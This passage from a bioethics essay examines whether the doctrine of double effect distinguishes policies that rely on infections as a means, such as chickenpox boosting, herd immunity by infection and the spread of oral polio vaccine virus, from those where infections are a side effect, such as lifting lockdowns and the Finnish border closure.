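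The comparison with the transplant case is imperfect because the five patients never had the organs, while adults have been getting immune boosts for years. Most of these adults also caught the virus before any vaccine could have protected them. This may give them a claim to help from the health service, such as a shingles vaccine, but it is a poor reason to let another generation of children catch chickenpox.

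### Does a shingles vaccine defeat proportionality?

If adults can get the same protection from an injection, a government that uses children's infections instead seems to violate the minimisation requirement. Luyten and colleagues cite trials in which the shingles vaccine then available halved cases in adults aged 60 and over and cut the burden of illness by about 60%. They argue that adults who could protect themselves but don't bother have a weaker claim to protection from others.

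That argument does not apply to the people who would get most of the extra shingles in the 2009 model, because they were middle-aged and too young for the planned shingles vaccination programme. If the health service does not offer a 45-year-old the vaccine, she has not neglected to protect herself. The same is true of people who cannot have a vaccine for medical reasons or do not respond to it. Also, according to modelling that Luyten and colleagues cite, adding shingles vaccination for older adults would turn the overall loss of health into a gain in only some scenarios.

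So the existence of a vaccine did not by itself defeat the case for relying on boosting, but it did mean the government had to explain why it couldn't offer the vaccine to younger adults, or find some other way to reduce the extra shingles. The JCVI objected that vaccinating both groups was poor value for money. Under the minimisation requirement, that objection is not always sufficient, since the government may owe some extra spending to the people it leaves at risk.

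The requirement is now easier to meet. Since 2023 Britain has used a newer shingles vaccine that the JCVI considers more effective. Britain offers it to people over 50 with severely weakened immune systems and plans eventually to offer it to everyone at 60. Adults in their forties would still depend on any boost they get from exposure to chickenpox, but there are fewer shingles cases left for children's infections to prevent.

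Vaccination was a safer alternative for the children too. Two doses of the chickenpox vaccine prevent more than nine in ten cases, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Vaccination against chickenpox* (2020). If adults with money can be expected to protect themselves, small children have a stronger claim to the state's help because they have no money of their own.

### Lollipops, flu vaccines and closed schools

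The most detailed criticism of Malm and Navin is that their principle extends too far. They wrote that a policy of making children worse off for the benefit of vulnerable old people is "always unethical", even if it saves money or increases overall wellbeing. In *Are Generational Welfare Trades Always Unjust?*, Veit, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) argue that this is absurd. They imagine a case in which hundreds of elderly people could live for several more years if one child gave up a lollipop. Malm and Navin's principle would forbid making the child give it up.

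This is a good objection to the word "always". It is a much weaker defense of the chickenpox policy, because someone can accept the trade-off in the lollipop case and still think that several days of illness, with a small risk of something worse, is too much to ask. On the comparative version of double effect, an enormous benefit can justify a trivial harm even when the harm is a means. Veit and colleagues point out that most Kantians also accept exceptions when the benefit is large enough relative to the harm.

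Their real examples are harder for Malm and Navin. One is vaccinating children against flu. Children are major spreaders of flu, and old people often respond poorly to the vaccine, so vaccinating children may prevent more deaths than vaccinating the old. Yet most children gain little, since flu rarely kills them unless they are very young. The other is closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus was much more dangerous to older people than to children.

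Double effect can distinguish flu vaccination and school closures from boosting. Vaccinating a child against flu protects her grandparents by making her immune, and it would work just as well if the injection were painless. Closing a school slows the virus by reducing contact between children, and it would still do so if pupils learned just as much at home. With chickenpox, the child's infection is itself what protects adults. Malm and Navin can therefore use the doctrine to condemn boosting without condemning the other two policies, although those would still have to be proportionate. In *Harming Children to Benefit Others* (2020), their response to critics, Malm and Navin maintain that their view does not rule out lockdowns.

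Before 2026, the NHS also vaccinated some children against chickenpox to protect other people. For example, it offered the vaccine free to the brothers and sisters of a child with leukaemia so that they would not bring the virus home. Few people would say that this used the siblings wrongly. The vaccine protected them too, and any discomfort from the injection played no part in protecting the sick child.

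Vaccinating children for others' benefit may still be unfair. Kraaijeveld (2023), in *On the Concept and Ethics of Vaccination for the Sake of Others*, points out that when a vaccine does little for the people who receive it, one group may bear most of the burdens while another gets most of the benefits. We would miss this kind of unfairness if we judged a policy only by whether it uses harm as a means.

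Veit and colleagues defend these trades with a collective duty of easy rescue, which Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu proposed in 2018. An individual has a duty to save a drowning child if the burden on her is small. Similarly, a group that could achieve herd immunity ought to do so if the total burden is small and the group can divide it so that each member's share is also small. Veit and colleagues add that any risk to children must be minimised and proportionate, and that adults should make every effort to include children in the decision and help them understand how they are helping others.

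The chickenpox policy is hard to defend as a duty of easy rescue. Each child's *expected* harm may be small, but the harm can't be spread evenly, because most children have a week of itching while a few have a stroke or a serious bacterial infection. Many British children also used to catch chickenpox at an age when it is hard to explain the benefits to them, let alone give them a say. It also seems odd to describe the children as rescuers when a shingles vaccine would let many adults protect themselves, so the duty of easy rescue is a better argument for vaccinating adults against shingles than for leaving children unvaccinated.

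Veit and colleagues also challenge the argument from parents' and doctors' duties. They point out that a good parent teaches a child to care for older people and give to charity, even when this requires some sacrifice from the child, and that paediatricians recruit children for research that involves minor harms and benefits other people. These examples show that neither parents nor doctors must always put one child's interests first. But paediatricians ask for a parent's permission before enrolling a child, and families can refuse at no charge. British parents who wanted to opt their children out of boosting had to buy the vaccine.

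### Would the children have agreed?

The best argument in Veit and colleagues' reply concerns hypothetical consent. Children grow up, so a policy that mildly harms them now might benefit them greatly as adults. Veit and colleagues think that people choosing a policy behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own age, might well accept a mild illness in childhood in return for less shingles later. If so, nobody is sacrificing one group to another, because everyone bears the harm as a child and gets the benefit as an adult.

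The children would need boosts as adults mainly because they caught chickenpox, which weakens this defence. A vaccinated child grows up with a much lower risk of shingles, even if she never meets an infected child again. Nobody who cared only about her would have her give up the vaccine, which protects her against chickenpox now and shingles later, for the chance of occasional boosts that only partly control a virus she would otherwise probably not carry in its natural form.

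Postponing vaccination protects people who already carry the natural virus, but each delay lets another group of children catch it. Thirty years later those children are middle-aged, and the same argument for leaving the next generation unvaccinated applies to them. A person behind the veil who might belong to any of these generations would want vaccination to begin with one of them. She might ask the government to ease the transition for the adults who lose out, but she would have little reason to want vaccination postponed indefinitely.

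### Refusals that do not depend on boosting

Other commentators sided with Malm and Navin. Lanphier (2020), in *The Strawman at the Pox Party*, is persuaded by their argument that it is unjust to permit avoidable harm to children by "knowingly and purposefully" not vaccinating them. Bester (2020), in *Not Society's Sacrificial Lambs*, describes the policy being criticized as withholding the vaccine "purely to prevent zoster [shingles] in older adults". Few governments have had that motive alone. Most weigh boosting alongside the price of the vaccine and the severity of the disease, so an argument against a policy with that single motive may not apply to them.

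Someone can therefore reject the boosting argument and still hesitate to introduce the vaccine. Pierik (2020) answered the title question of *Introducing Routine Varicella Vaccination?* with "Not so Fast!" That same year, the Health Council of the Netherlands advised against routine vaccination in the European part of the country on other grounds, mainly that chickenpox causes little serious illness there. Almost all Dutch children catch it before they are five, usually without complications.

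On this reasoning, the infections are a side effect. If the virus disappeared tomorrow, the Dutch would welcome this and have even less reason to buy the vaccine. The council mentioned shingles only to say that vaccination's uncertain effect on shingles made cost-effectiveness difficult to assess. It thought the vaccine would be good value if only chickenpox were counted, so a critic could still ask why it was not worth buying, but that dispute would be about proportionality and not about using children.

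The council's second reason partly resembles the boosting policy. The council feared that if too few parents accepted the vaccine, the virus would circulate less, and the remaining unvaccinated children would catch it later in life, when it is often more severe. This concern for unvaccinated people is reasonable, but the government would be withholding the vaccine from children whose parents want it, partly so that those children's infections keep the virus circulating and others catch it early. Some children's illness would therefore be a means of protecting other people, even though no adult gets a boost.

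The council recommended the vaccine for Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba, the Caribbean islands that belong to the Netherlands. The virus does not circulate there constantly, so only 78% of residents have antibodies, compared with 95% in the European Netherlands. Outbreaks therefore affect adolescents and adults, who are more likely to have complications. The council reached opposite conclusions for the two populations because the amount of serious illness differed, which suggests that the main reason it gave was its real one.

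### Utilitarians, contractualists and better evidence

Classic utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally and choose the policy that produces the most wellbeing overall, even if that policy depends on some people becoming ill. Considering only health, not costs, Luyten and colleagues concluded in 2014 that utilitarianism supported leaving children unvaccinated, at least until better evidence arrived. In the United States, vaccination had reduced hospital admissions for chickenpox by up to 88% and deaths by more than 74%. But a model for England and Wales predicted that the health lost to extra shingles would exceed the health gained from preventing chickenpox.

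Later evidence weakens that case considerably. The calculation for 100 infected children gives these results under different assumptions about boosting:

| Effect of one exposure | Shingles prevented among parents | How many times worse than chickenpox shingles must be to justify the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Complete protection for 20 years (2009 model) | 16 cases | 6 |
| Partial protection for 20 years (Forbes and colleagues) | 5 cases | 22 |
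| Complete protection for 3 years (JCVI in 2023) | 2 cases | 42 |

The last column omits the shingles that the children will get later. Once utilitarians include it, the case for infection is doubtful even on the 2009 assumptions. Someone who counts everyone equally should count people who live a century from now, and by then vaccination would have greatly reduced shingles. Luyten and colleagues' utilitarian verdict therefore seems to depend on how many years the models cover and how much weight they give to later benefits. Forbes and colleagues are right that their findings alone cannot justify or rule out a vaccination schedule, but the findings make the utilitarian argument for infection much harder to defend.

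Luyten and colleagues argued in 2014 that contractualism favours vaccinating children against chickenpox. They imagine free and equal people agreeing on principles that even those who lose from them could accept. Such people would want the freedom to protect their own health through vaccination. They would also refuse to impose very large losses on a few people for small benefits to many. Luyten and colleagues think vaccinating children wouldn't impose such losses on adults who can't have a shingles vaccine, because shingles rarely kills or permanently disables anyone and people accept similar risks from traffic and food. They also give no extra weight to the children's youth, since many of the adults affected would be fairly young too.

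They also argue that cautious people would give more weight to the certain benefit of preventing chickenpox than to the uncertain loss of boosting. The British household study makes it more likely that boosting is real, so uncertainty now weakens adults' claims less. But newer estimates of the loss are much smaller than those from 2009, so on balance contractualists have more reason to vaccinate.

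Under double effect, better evidence makes vaccination easier to defend, because the side effect that needs a proportionate reason appears smaller. On the comparative version, it makes leaving children unvaccinated harder to defend, because the infections achieve less. But it does not affect the objection that the infections are a means, because officials who count on boosting rely on children falling ill for somebody else's benefit, whether they expect the protection to last three years or twenty.

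## Does double effect separate herd immunity by infection from lifting lockdowns?

A government can let COVID-19 spread to build up immunity, or it can lift a lockdown so that people can work and see their families. More people catch the virus either way. Double effect seems to treat the two policies differently, because the infections are an intended means in the first and a side effect in the second. But the usual objection to both policies is that people will die, and the deaths are a side effect in both cases.

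### The herd immunity threshold

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects only R0 × (1 − *p*) others. The epidemic shrinks once that number falls below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than the herd immunity threshold:

1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 2.5, for example, the threshold is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%.

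Infections continue after an epidemic passes the herd immunity threshold. If each case infects 0.99 other people on average, 100 cases still lead to 99 more. In the simplest model with an R0 of 2.5, an epidemic that nobody tries to slow eventually infects about 89% of people, because so many are already infectious when it passes the 60% threshold. Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, add that R0 is not a fixed property of a virus, since researchers estimate it from the early phase of particular epidemics and it varies with how people live. The threshold formula also does not account for the seasons or the fact that people do not mix at random.

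A more basic problem is that immunity to the COVID-19 virus makes later illness less severe but does not block infection for long, and new variants can infect people who have it. Immunity to measles, by contrast, usually prevents reinfection, so a country that stays above the herd immunity threshold can eliminate the disease. According to Bullen and colleagues, studies of related coronaviruses suggest a typical gap of one to two years between infections, so a population can reach the threshold for COVID-19 and then fall below it again. They conclude that eliminating COVID-19 through herd immunity was impossible, and that asking whether countries had reached the threshold was wasted effort.

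Immunity still did some good, since a smaller share of infected people died in later waves. The Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, who supported a strategy based on natural immunity, also accepts that such immunity "does not durably block infection", but she says in *Sunetra Gupta Witness Statement* (2023) that protection from severe disease can last for life.

If she is right, the lasting benefit of an infection goes mostly to the person who had it. An old woman who has avoided the virus benefits from her neighbours' infections only while their immunity stops them from passing it on, and that effect fades. This weakens the case for infecting some people to protect others, whatever double effect implies.

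### Focused protection

Gupta wrote the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 with two other academics, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff. They proposed "focused protection", in which people at low risk would return to normal life and become immune through infection, while society shielded those at high risk. Yamey (2020), in *The White House Wants to Achieve Herd Immunity*, reports that senior Trump administration officials said the White House endorsed the declaration.

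Focused protection would meet the minimisation requirement through shielding. Yamey, a professor of global health, thought shielding would be impossible and inhumane. More than 40% of Americans had medical conditions that increased their risk, and many old people live with their children and grandchildren. Sweden, which he says tried something similar, had at least half of its COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes. If shielding fails, the people the policy was supposed to protect are the most likely to die as a result.

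If no vaccine had been coming, a defender could have argued soundly that nearly everyone would catch the virus eventually, so it was better for the young to catch it first. The policy would then have changed the order of infections without sacrificing anyone. But Britain approved a vaccine in December 2020, two months after the declaration, so anyone who avoided infection that winter had a chance to get some protection before encountering the virus.

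### What was Britain trying to do in March 2020?

Critics accused the British government of pursuing herd immunity before it imposed a lockdown on 23 March 2020. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, reported on the government's decisions. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the initial approach as slowing the spread of the virus and does not mention herd immunity. It says that by 13 March this approach clearly risked overwhelming the health service, and that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. But according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Hallett also discussed timing measures closer to the peak of the spread to help build up herd immunity.

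Two committees of MPs had reached a harsher verdict in a joint report of October 2021. They said the government's gradual approach "amounted in practice to accepting that herd immunity by infection was the inevitable outcome". According to The Independent, the MPs said the government took this approach because it wanted to protect the economy and because its scientific advisers believed that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second wave later in the year.

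Those reasons have different implications under double effect. If the government delayed restrictions to protect the economy, the infections were a side effect. If it delayed them to prevent a second wave, it was relying on enough people catching the virus in spring to leave fewer who could catch it in autumn. "Accepting" an outcome sounds like tolerating a side effect, so the word does not fit the second reason.

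Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, disputes the Inquiry's account. According to the BBC, he says experts advised against serious restrictions because the country would reach "natural herd immunity" by September. The experts may have wanted people to become immune, or they may have thought nothing could stop the virus from spreading. To tell which, we would have to know what they would have advised if they had thought suppression could work.

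### Di Nucci's argument

In June 2020, almost everyone rejected herd immunity by infection, while most countries had started to lift their lockdowns. That month, in *Herd immunity and lifting lockdowns*, the philosopher Di Nucci asked whether double effect could explain why people condemned the first policy and accepted the second.

He first sets out the case that the two policies differ. Herd immunity requires at least 60% of people to catch the virus. If 1% of them die, the government sacrifices 0.6% of its population, or about 2 million people in the United States, and these deaths look like a means of saving the rest. Lifting a lockdown also leads to more deaths, but they look like a side effect because they don't help reopen shops or schools.

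Di Nucci then rejects this distinction because nobody has to die for a population to become immune. A government pursuing herd immunity would be glad if everyone recovered, as would a government lifting a lockdown. In both cases, the deaths are foreseen but do not help achieve the goal. If double effect can justify lifting lockdowns, it can also justify pursuing herd immunity, provided that the benefits are proportionate.

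He takes this as a sign of a general weakness in the doctrine, the problem of closeness. He also warns that rejecting the argument for herd immunity may mean giving up the same defence of lifting lockdowns. He asks whether governments that imposed lockdowns to save lives can deny responsibility for the lives lost when they lift the lockdowns. Defenders of double effect do not have to deny this responsibility, because the proportionality condition covers foreseen deaths too.

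Di Nucci is right about the deaths, but he does not ask the same question about the infections. Suppose that people went back to work and school and, by luck, nobody caught anything. A government that wanted to revive the economy would still get what it wanted, but one that wanted herd immunity would not, because the population would be as vulnerable as before. The infections are therefore a means to herd immunity but a side effect of lifting a lockdown.

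How much this matters depends on whether infection is itself a harm. Many infected people have no symptoms, while others develop long COVID, which can last for months. On the narrow conception, a government that needs infections only to produce immunity intends the infections but not the suffering they cause. McMahan's revised doctrine also covers harms that infection is highly likely to cause. These might include serious illness in a frail man of ninety, but not in a healthy student. His test therefore makes a plan to infect people of all ages harder to justify than focused protection.

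### Is 0.6% the right figure?

Di Nucci multiplies the share of the population that must be infected by the case fatality rate, the number of deaths per diagnosed case. He needs the infection fatality rate, which also counts undiagnosed infections. Many people with mild symptoms were never tested in early 2020, so the infection fatality rate was lower. If doctors had diagnosed half of all infections, a case fatality rate of 1% would mean that 0.5% of infected people died. Infecting 60% of the population would then kill 0.3% of it.

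His 1% is also at the top of the range in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, which puts the overall case fatality ratio between 0.5% and 1%. Yamey's figures for Manaus, Brazil, are lower still, with 66% of the city infected and 1 in 500 residents killed, or about 0.3% of those infected. At that rate, infecting 60% of a population would kill 0.18% of it. But Yamey also cites projections that a herd immunity strategy would kill 1 million to 2.5 million Americans, or 0.3% to 0.8% of the population.

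So 0.6% is a possible result for a country like the United States, even though Di Nucci's method is wrong. It is not a minimum, but he writes "at least 0.6%". The true figure would depend heavily on who caught the virus, because the risk of death was much greater for people over 75. Other factors he omits would raise it. An epidemic can infect far more people than the threshold requires, full hospitals save fewer patients, and fading immunity leads to further rounds of infection.

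### Does direct agency restore the difference?

On Quinn's account, a government can cause harm through direct agency without intending anyone's death. If it wants 60% of the population to catch the virus, the infected people serve its purpose, and some of them die of the infection. Their deaths count against the government even though the deaths themselves did not serve that purpose.

This answers Di Nucci for some of the deaths, but probably not for most of the deaths that would occur under focused protection. The policy depends on low-risk people catching the virus and is meant to keep everyone else from catching it. Infections among nursing home residents are therefore not part of the plan, even if it fails to prevent them.

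Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 8 million younger people, of whom 0.05% would die if infected, and 2 million older people, of whom 4% would die. The government wants 6 million people, 60% of the population, to be infected. It could let the virus spread evenly or try to confine it to younger people.

| Policy | Deaths among the young | Deaths among the old | Deaths that involve direct agency |
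|---|---|---|---|
| The virus infects 60% of each group | 2,400 | 48,000 | 50,400 |
| 6 million young people infected, and 10% of the old despite shielding | 3,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 million young people infected, and 40% of the old despite shielding | 3,000 | 32,000 | 3,000 |

Shielding greatly affects the number of deaths and how they are classified. But when shielding works badly, 24,000 more people die than when it works well, and none of these extra deaths involves direct agency. Someone who looked only at direct agency would therefore see no difference between careful and careless shielding. The minimisation requirement and the proportionality condition have to account for that difference.

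Quinn's account also has trouble with lifting lockdowns. Suppose a government urges waiters to return to work to revive the economy, and some catch the virus from customers and die. These deaths involve direct agency too, because they result from the government deliberately involving the waiters for its own purpose. The agency is opportunistic, since the economy benefits from the waiters' presence, whereas in herd immunity by infection it is mostly eliminative. Quinn thought opportunistic agency was harder to justify, so his account could imply that reopening restaurants is worse than spreading the virus on purpose.

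Waiters are paid, and many wanted to go back to work, which makes their involvement easier to justify. But some low-risk adults would also choose normal life under focused protection, knowing the risk. In both cases, consent is weaker for people who cannot afford to stay at home, and young children sent back to school cannot consent at all.

We could get a more plausible result by counting only harms that come from the useful part of someone's involvement. The waiters' deaths would then not count, because the waiters are useful for serving food and it is the virus that kills them. Deaths under the herd immunity policy would count, because the government needs the same infection that kills people. Someone might reply that the government needs only immunity and that infection is merely how people acquire it, which is Bennett's point about the bomber whose victims need only seem dead. This reply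 is unconvincing before there is a vaccine, because infection is then the only way to make people immune.

This version of direct agency is better at distinguishing justifications than policies. For example, two governments might lift the same restrictions, one to reopen schools and the other to spread immunity. The Great Barrington Declaration relied on both kinds of reason, since its supporters also thought that lockdowns did great harm.

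We can judge such a mixed case by again leaving out the benefits that depend on infection. If reopening does more good than harm without counting the resulting immunity, it does not matter much that some officials also hoped for herd immunity. If it does more good than harm only when the immunity is counted, the government is relying on some people's infections to justify the policy.

### Are people in lockdown bystanders?

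Keeping a lockdown in place harms people too. Bhattacharya described lockdowns' harm to less vulnerable people as "collateral damage", a military term for unintended harm to civilians. Kamm objects that locking these people down is not a side effect. A lockdown works by keeping people apart, so confining them is an intended means of protecting others. The government need not intend anyone to lose a job, but it deliberately confines the people who do. The tactical bomber's plan, by contrast, does not depend on the people who live near the munitions factory.

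On this basis alone, lockdowns would be harder to justify than collateral damage in war. But Kamm thinks they can be easier to justify, because people who unknowingly carry a virus are what she calls innocent threats, not bystanders. Innocent threats endanger others without being morally responsible for it. The standard example is a man whom a villain throws at someone else.

In her view, an innocent threat has more responsibility to avoid harming others than those people have to avoid being harmed. Someone with epilepsy should take precautions against hitting people during a seizure, even if those people could protect themselves slightly more easily. But if the man in the air can avoid killing someone only by swerving into a wall, he may have to accept a broken leg, but not his own death. Potential victims may also have to accept some burden. For example, if a carrier has difficulty breathing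 in a mask that prevents transmission, the people around him might have a duty to wear masks that protect themselves.

Some writers on public health overlook this difference between threats and bystanders. The economist Olga Yakusheva supported lockdowns but worried that they also burdened people who did not benefit from them. Kamm answers that a carrier who stays at home is only keeping himself from making his neighbours worse off, not benefiting them, and that it may be fair for him to bear a burden for this without getting anything in return.

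Kamm also criticises how two medical writers, Margaret Mitchell and Graham Attipoe, use the trolley problem. They compared ending a lockdown with turning the trolley, because it removes an economic threat to many people and exposes a smaller number to death. They took double effect to forbid direct harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge, and to permit indirect harm. They worried that the doctrine makes the deaths from ending a lockdown seem acceptable, since these deaths come later and are hard to trace to the decision.

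This is a mistake about double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, however quick or obvious the harm is. The doctrine forbids toppling the man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, even if it is done by a switch and a long chain of machinery, but it does not forbid releasing a gas that saves five people merely because the gas will immediately kill a bystander as a side effect.

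Kamm offers a better comparison, which she calls the Lazy Susan Case. Five people are on a large turntable in the path of a trolley. You can turn the table to move them out of the way, but their bodies will then hit and kill someone standing near its edge. As with the end of a lockdown, the people you free become a threat to somebody else. The comparison is still imperfect, because governments introduced lockdowns to stop people from spreading the virus, whereas the trolley was not there to stop the five from hurting anyone. Once free, some people may also refuse simple precautions, such as wearing a mask, and they are then no longer innocent.

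Kamm does not conclude that lockdowns should continue. She points out that a person released from lockdown may pose only a very small risk to each person around him, a point that Frick's work on social risk supports. But each person who dies loses far more than each person who stays at home.

Kamm's argument is clearest for isolating someone who has the virus. A lockdown also confines millions of people who do not have it and never will, including frail people who are far more likely to be harmed than to harm others. Kamm accepts that a carrier may pose only a risk of harm, and that only some of the people in lockdown would harm others. To justify confining the rest, the government has to rely on the chance that they are carriers, so it needs a stronger justification when infections are rare or when it could find the carriers by testing.

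Treating people as innocent threats does not help the case for herd immunity by infection either. A person who has recovered is less of a threat to others for a while, but she first has to catch the virus, which makes her a threat.

### Roadblocks in Finland

In late March 2020, the Finnish government closed the borders of Uusimaa, the province around Helsinki, for two weeks. Uusimaa had far more recorded infections than the rest of the country, and the government wanted to give hospitals time to prepare. Häyry (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes the argument that followed.

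Two lawyers, Martin Scheinin and Pauli Rautiainen, said that closing the provincial border violated the human rights of people at high risk. Some old people might have been safer in their summer cottages outside the province. If they had to stay in the city, they could catch the virus and die, so the government was redirecting a threat towards a few people to save many, as in the trolley problem. The lawyers also said that a government should not make a decision if even one person would die because of it. This standard is too strict to be useful, since leaving the border open could also have killed someone.

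The philosopher Antti Kauppinen replied that Philippa Foot had used the trolley case to explain, without adopting consequentialism, how turning the trolley could be right. Häyry checks this defence against the four conditions of double effect. If the government had good evidence that the closure would save many more people than it killed, the deaths were proportionate. The deaths did not help anyone else survive, and the government would have been content if nobody had died. The closure therefore meets three of the conditions with respect to deaths.

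Häyry concludes that double effect does not apply when we consider liberty. The plan depended on the police and the army stopping people from crossing the border. The government intended this restriction, and Häyry doubts that such an act is good or neutral in itself.

Häyry is right that the restriction was an intended means, for the reason Kamm gives about lockdowns. But the doctrine could still bear on the closure. Häyry calls restrictions of freedom wrong unless there is a strong enough justification, which leaves open whether this one was wrong. A defender of the comparative version could treat the old people's deaths as a side effect and demand a stronger justification for the loss of liberty. The minimisation requirement would also raise the question, suggested by the lawyers' argument, of whether the government could have let people at high risk go to their cottages after a test or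 a period of isolation.

Kauppinen and his colleague Simo Kyllönen later defended the closure by a "principle of the smallest harm", which permits an act that is not wrong in itself and saves a larger group, even if it harms someone as a side effect. Häyry thinks this amounts to utilitarianism if it gives no weight to the loss of liberty. That is a fair criticism of how they applied the principle, though a utilitarian would not care whether the harm was a side effect.

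By late April, Finland's public health institute was suggesting that more healthy people should be allowed to catch the virus, to prevent another wave a few months later. Infection was the means of protection in this proposal, unlike in the closure of Uusimaa, where the old people who might have died behind the roadblocks would not have protected anyone by falling ill.

### A Catholic proposal

In *COVID-19 Policy-Making in a Country Divided*, two American doctors and a philosopher (McGovern, Flood and Carson, 2020) used double effect to look for a compromise between supporters and opponents of lockdowns. They thought most arguments about reopening came from utilitarians, who were too ready to suspend individual rights, or libertarians, who neglected the common good. Their proposed framework combines double effect with Catholic social teaching, which values both human dignity and the common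 good.

McGovern and colleagues accepted that restrictions had reduced deaths from COVID-19 but feared the unintended consequences might be starting to outweigh the benefits. American unemployment had risen from 3.5% to 14.7% by May 2020. Tens of millions of people had gone without important medical care, and isolation was increasing anxiety and depression.

Double effect suits these harms better than it suits the confinement itself. A cancer patient's missed scan does nothing to slow the virus, so the harm to her is a side effect. A government then has to ask whether the restrictions are proportionate and whether milder ones would work. McGovern and colleagues also wrote that it was unclear which restrictions were essential. Under the minimisation requirement, a government that cannot show a restriction is needed should look for a way to do without it, even if the restrictions as a whole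 prevent more deaths than they cause.

### Did British advisers plan to use children's infections?

In 2021 the JCVI considered whether to vaccinate healthy children against COVID-19. According to the minutes of its 20 May meeting, future generations would catch the virus in childhood if nobody vaccinated them, usually with mild illness, and this would protect them from severe disease throughout life. Circulation among children could therefore "periodically boost immunity in adults through exposure". This is the same idea as exogenous boosting of immunity to shingles.

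Critics said that the JCVI had considered using children to protect adults. In The Independent's *JCVI discussed herd immunity among children before not endorsing jab rollout*, a committee member denied this and said that the committee had been considering how immunity would benefit the children themselves once the virus became endemic. The member added that nobody should read the minutes as "using children to infect and naturally boost adults in the current pandemic".

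The denial fits part of the minutes. If a mild infection at five protects someone from a severe one at fifty, the child who bears the harm also gets the benefit, as parents hoped when they held pox parties. The denial does not explain the sentence about boosting adults, where others benefit. But although the minutes show that the committee considered this benefit to adults, they do not show that the committee relied on it.

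The committee's published reasons do not depend on children's infections boosting adults' immunity. The JCVI's *Statement on COVID-19 vaccination of children and young people aged 12-17 years* (2021), written in July, advised against universal vaccination of under-18s for the time being. Fewer than 30 under-18s had died of COVID-19 in England between February 2020 and March 2021, about 2 per million. The vaccines had rare but serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart, and the committee did not yet know their long-term consequences. It judged that the health benefits to children did not outweigh the potential risks, and that the benefits to other people were highly uncertain.

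The decision could still have been wrong. The virologist Stephen Griffin thought the minutes showed a bias towards treating children's infections as harmless. By the time the minutes became public that autumn, the virus had put more than 10,000 children in hospital, and an estimated 54,000 had long COVID. In September the committee had again declined to recommend the vaccine for healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it thought the benefit too small, but the country's chief medical officers then approved it. Griffin argued that the delay had wasted the summer holidays, when schools were closed. These objections concern how the committee weighed the children's own interests, and they would apply even if nobody had mentioned adults.

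François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, defended the committee by saying that its job was to compare benefits and risks "for this group alone". That was the main argument of the July statement, but the committee has also considered effects on other people. The same statement recommended vaccinating children aged 12 and over who lived with someone whose immune system was suppressed, mainly to protect that person. In 2009 the committee had rejected the chickenpox vaccine for children largely because of its expected effect on adults.

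## What if infection is only a by-product of protecting others?

The oral polio vaccine and the discharge of hospital patients into English care homes in 2020 both seem to be examples of policy B, in which a protective measure causes some infections but would work just as well without them. Even the absolute version of double effect does not rule out such a measure, because the infections are a side effect. The measure's defenders still have to show that the benefit is large enough and that there was no reasonable, safer way to achieve it.

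### How a polio vaccine can cause polio

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut. In roughly one infection in 200, it invades the nervous system and paralyses the person, often permanently. Two kinds of vaccine protect against it. The injected one contains killed virus, while the oral one, given as drops, contains a weakened live virus.

The weakened virus multiplies in a child's gut for several weeks, which produces strong immunity there. The child also sheds the virus in her stools, and where sanitation is poor it often infects her siblings and neighbours. Most of them never notice, and many become immune too.

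Only a few genetic changes keep the vaccine virus weak, and some copying errors reverse them as the virus multiplies. Occasionally the virus becomes dangerous again within weeks and paralyses the vaccinated child or a close contact. The usual estimate is about one case of this vaccine-associated paralysis per 2.7 million doses.

If few people in an area are immune, the vaccine virus can also pass from person to person for many months, accumulating more changes until it spreads and paralyses much as wild polio does. Epidemiologists call the changed virus circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

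The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a weekly count of people paralysed by vaccine-derived poliovirus, excluding isolated vaccine-associated cases. Its *Polio Global update* (2026) for 29 July lists 463 cases in 2024, 245 in 2025 and 95 by that date in 2026. Wild poliovirus now causes far fewer cases. The 12 August update lists 52 in 2025 and 18 by that date in 2026.

Wild polio is rare because of vaccination and would return if vaccination stopped, so these figures don't show that the vaccine does more harm than it prevents. Vaccine-derived outbreaks also depend on gaps in vaccination. Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports vaccine-derived cases in 13 countries and describes them as a problem in areas with low coverage.

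### Is the paralysis a side effect?

Andrade compares people who vaccinate to a bystander who turns a trolley away from five people and towards one. In his view, they are responsible for the few deaths that vaccines cause, and a very strict rule against doing harm would forbid them to vaccinate at all. He thinks vaccination is permissible because those deaths are not the means by which vaccines save lives. The campaign would succeed just as well if the vaccines killed nobody.

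Andrade discusses vaccines in general, but his test is easy to apply to the polio drops, and something close to it has already happened. In 2021 health workers began using nOPV2, a new oral vaccine against type 2 polio, one of the three types of the virus. Its designers altered the weakened virus to make it less likely to regain its strength. The new vaccine still makes children immune, as we would expect if paralysis contributes nothing to the protection.

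The drops therefore meet the third condition with respect to paralysis. They also meet the first, because vaccinating a child is a good type of act, and the second as Mangan understood it, because nobody running a campaign wants a child to be paralysed. Connell also requires the agent to obtain the good effect without the bad one if he can. This is harder to meet, because the injected vaccine cannot cause polio.

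### When the spread is part of the plan

The infection of contacts is harder to classify than the paralysis. Public health officials have long considered it an advantage that the drops immunise some children whom no health worker has reached.

The spread of vaccine virus to unvaccinated children can determine whether a polio campaign succeeds. Suppose that each case of polio infects six others when nobody is immune, so the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. A campaign reaches 80% of children, and every dose works. If the vaccine virus then spreads to a quarter of the children the campaign missed, 85% are immune and the epidemic should shrink. Without that spread, immunity would stay below the threshold. Officials who counted on the spread would be using those children's infections as a means, although any paralysis would still be a side effect.

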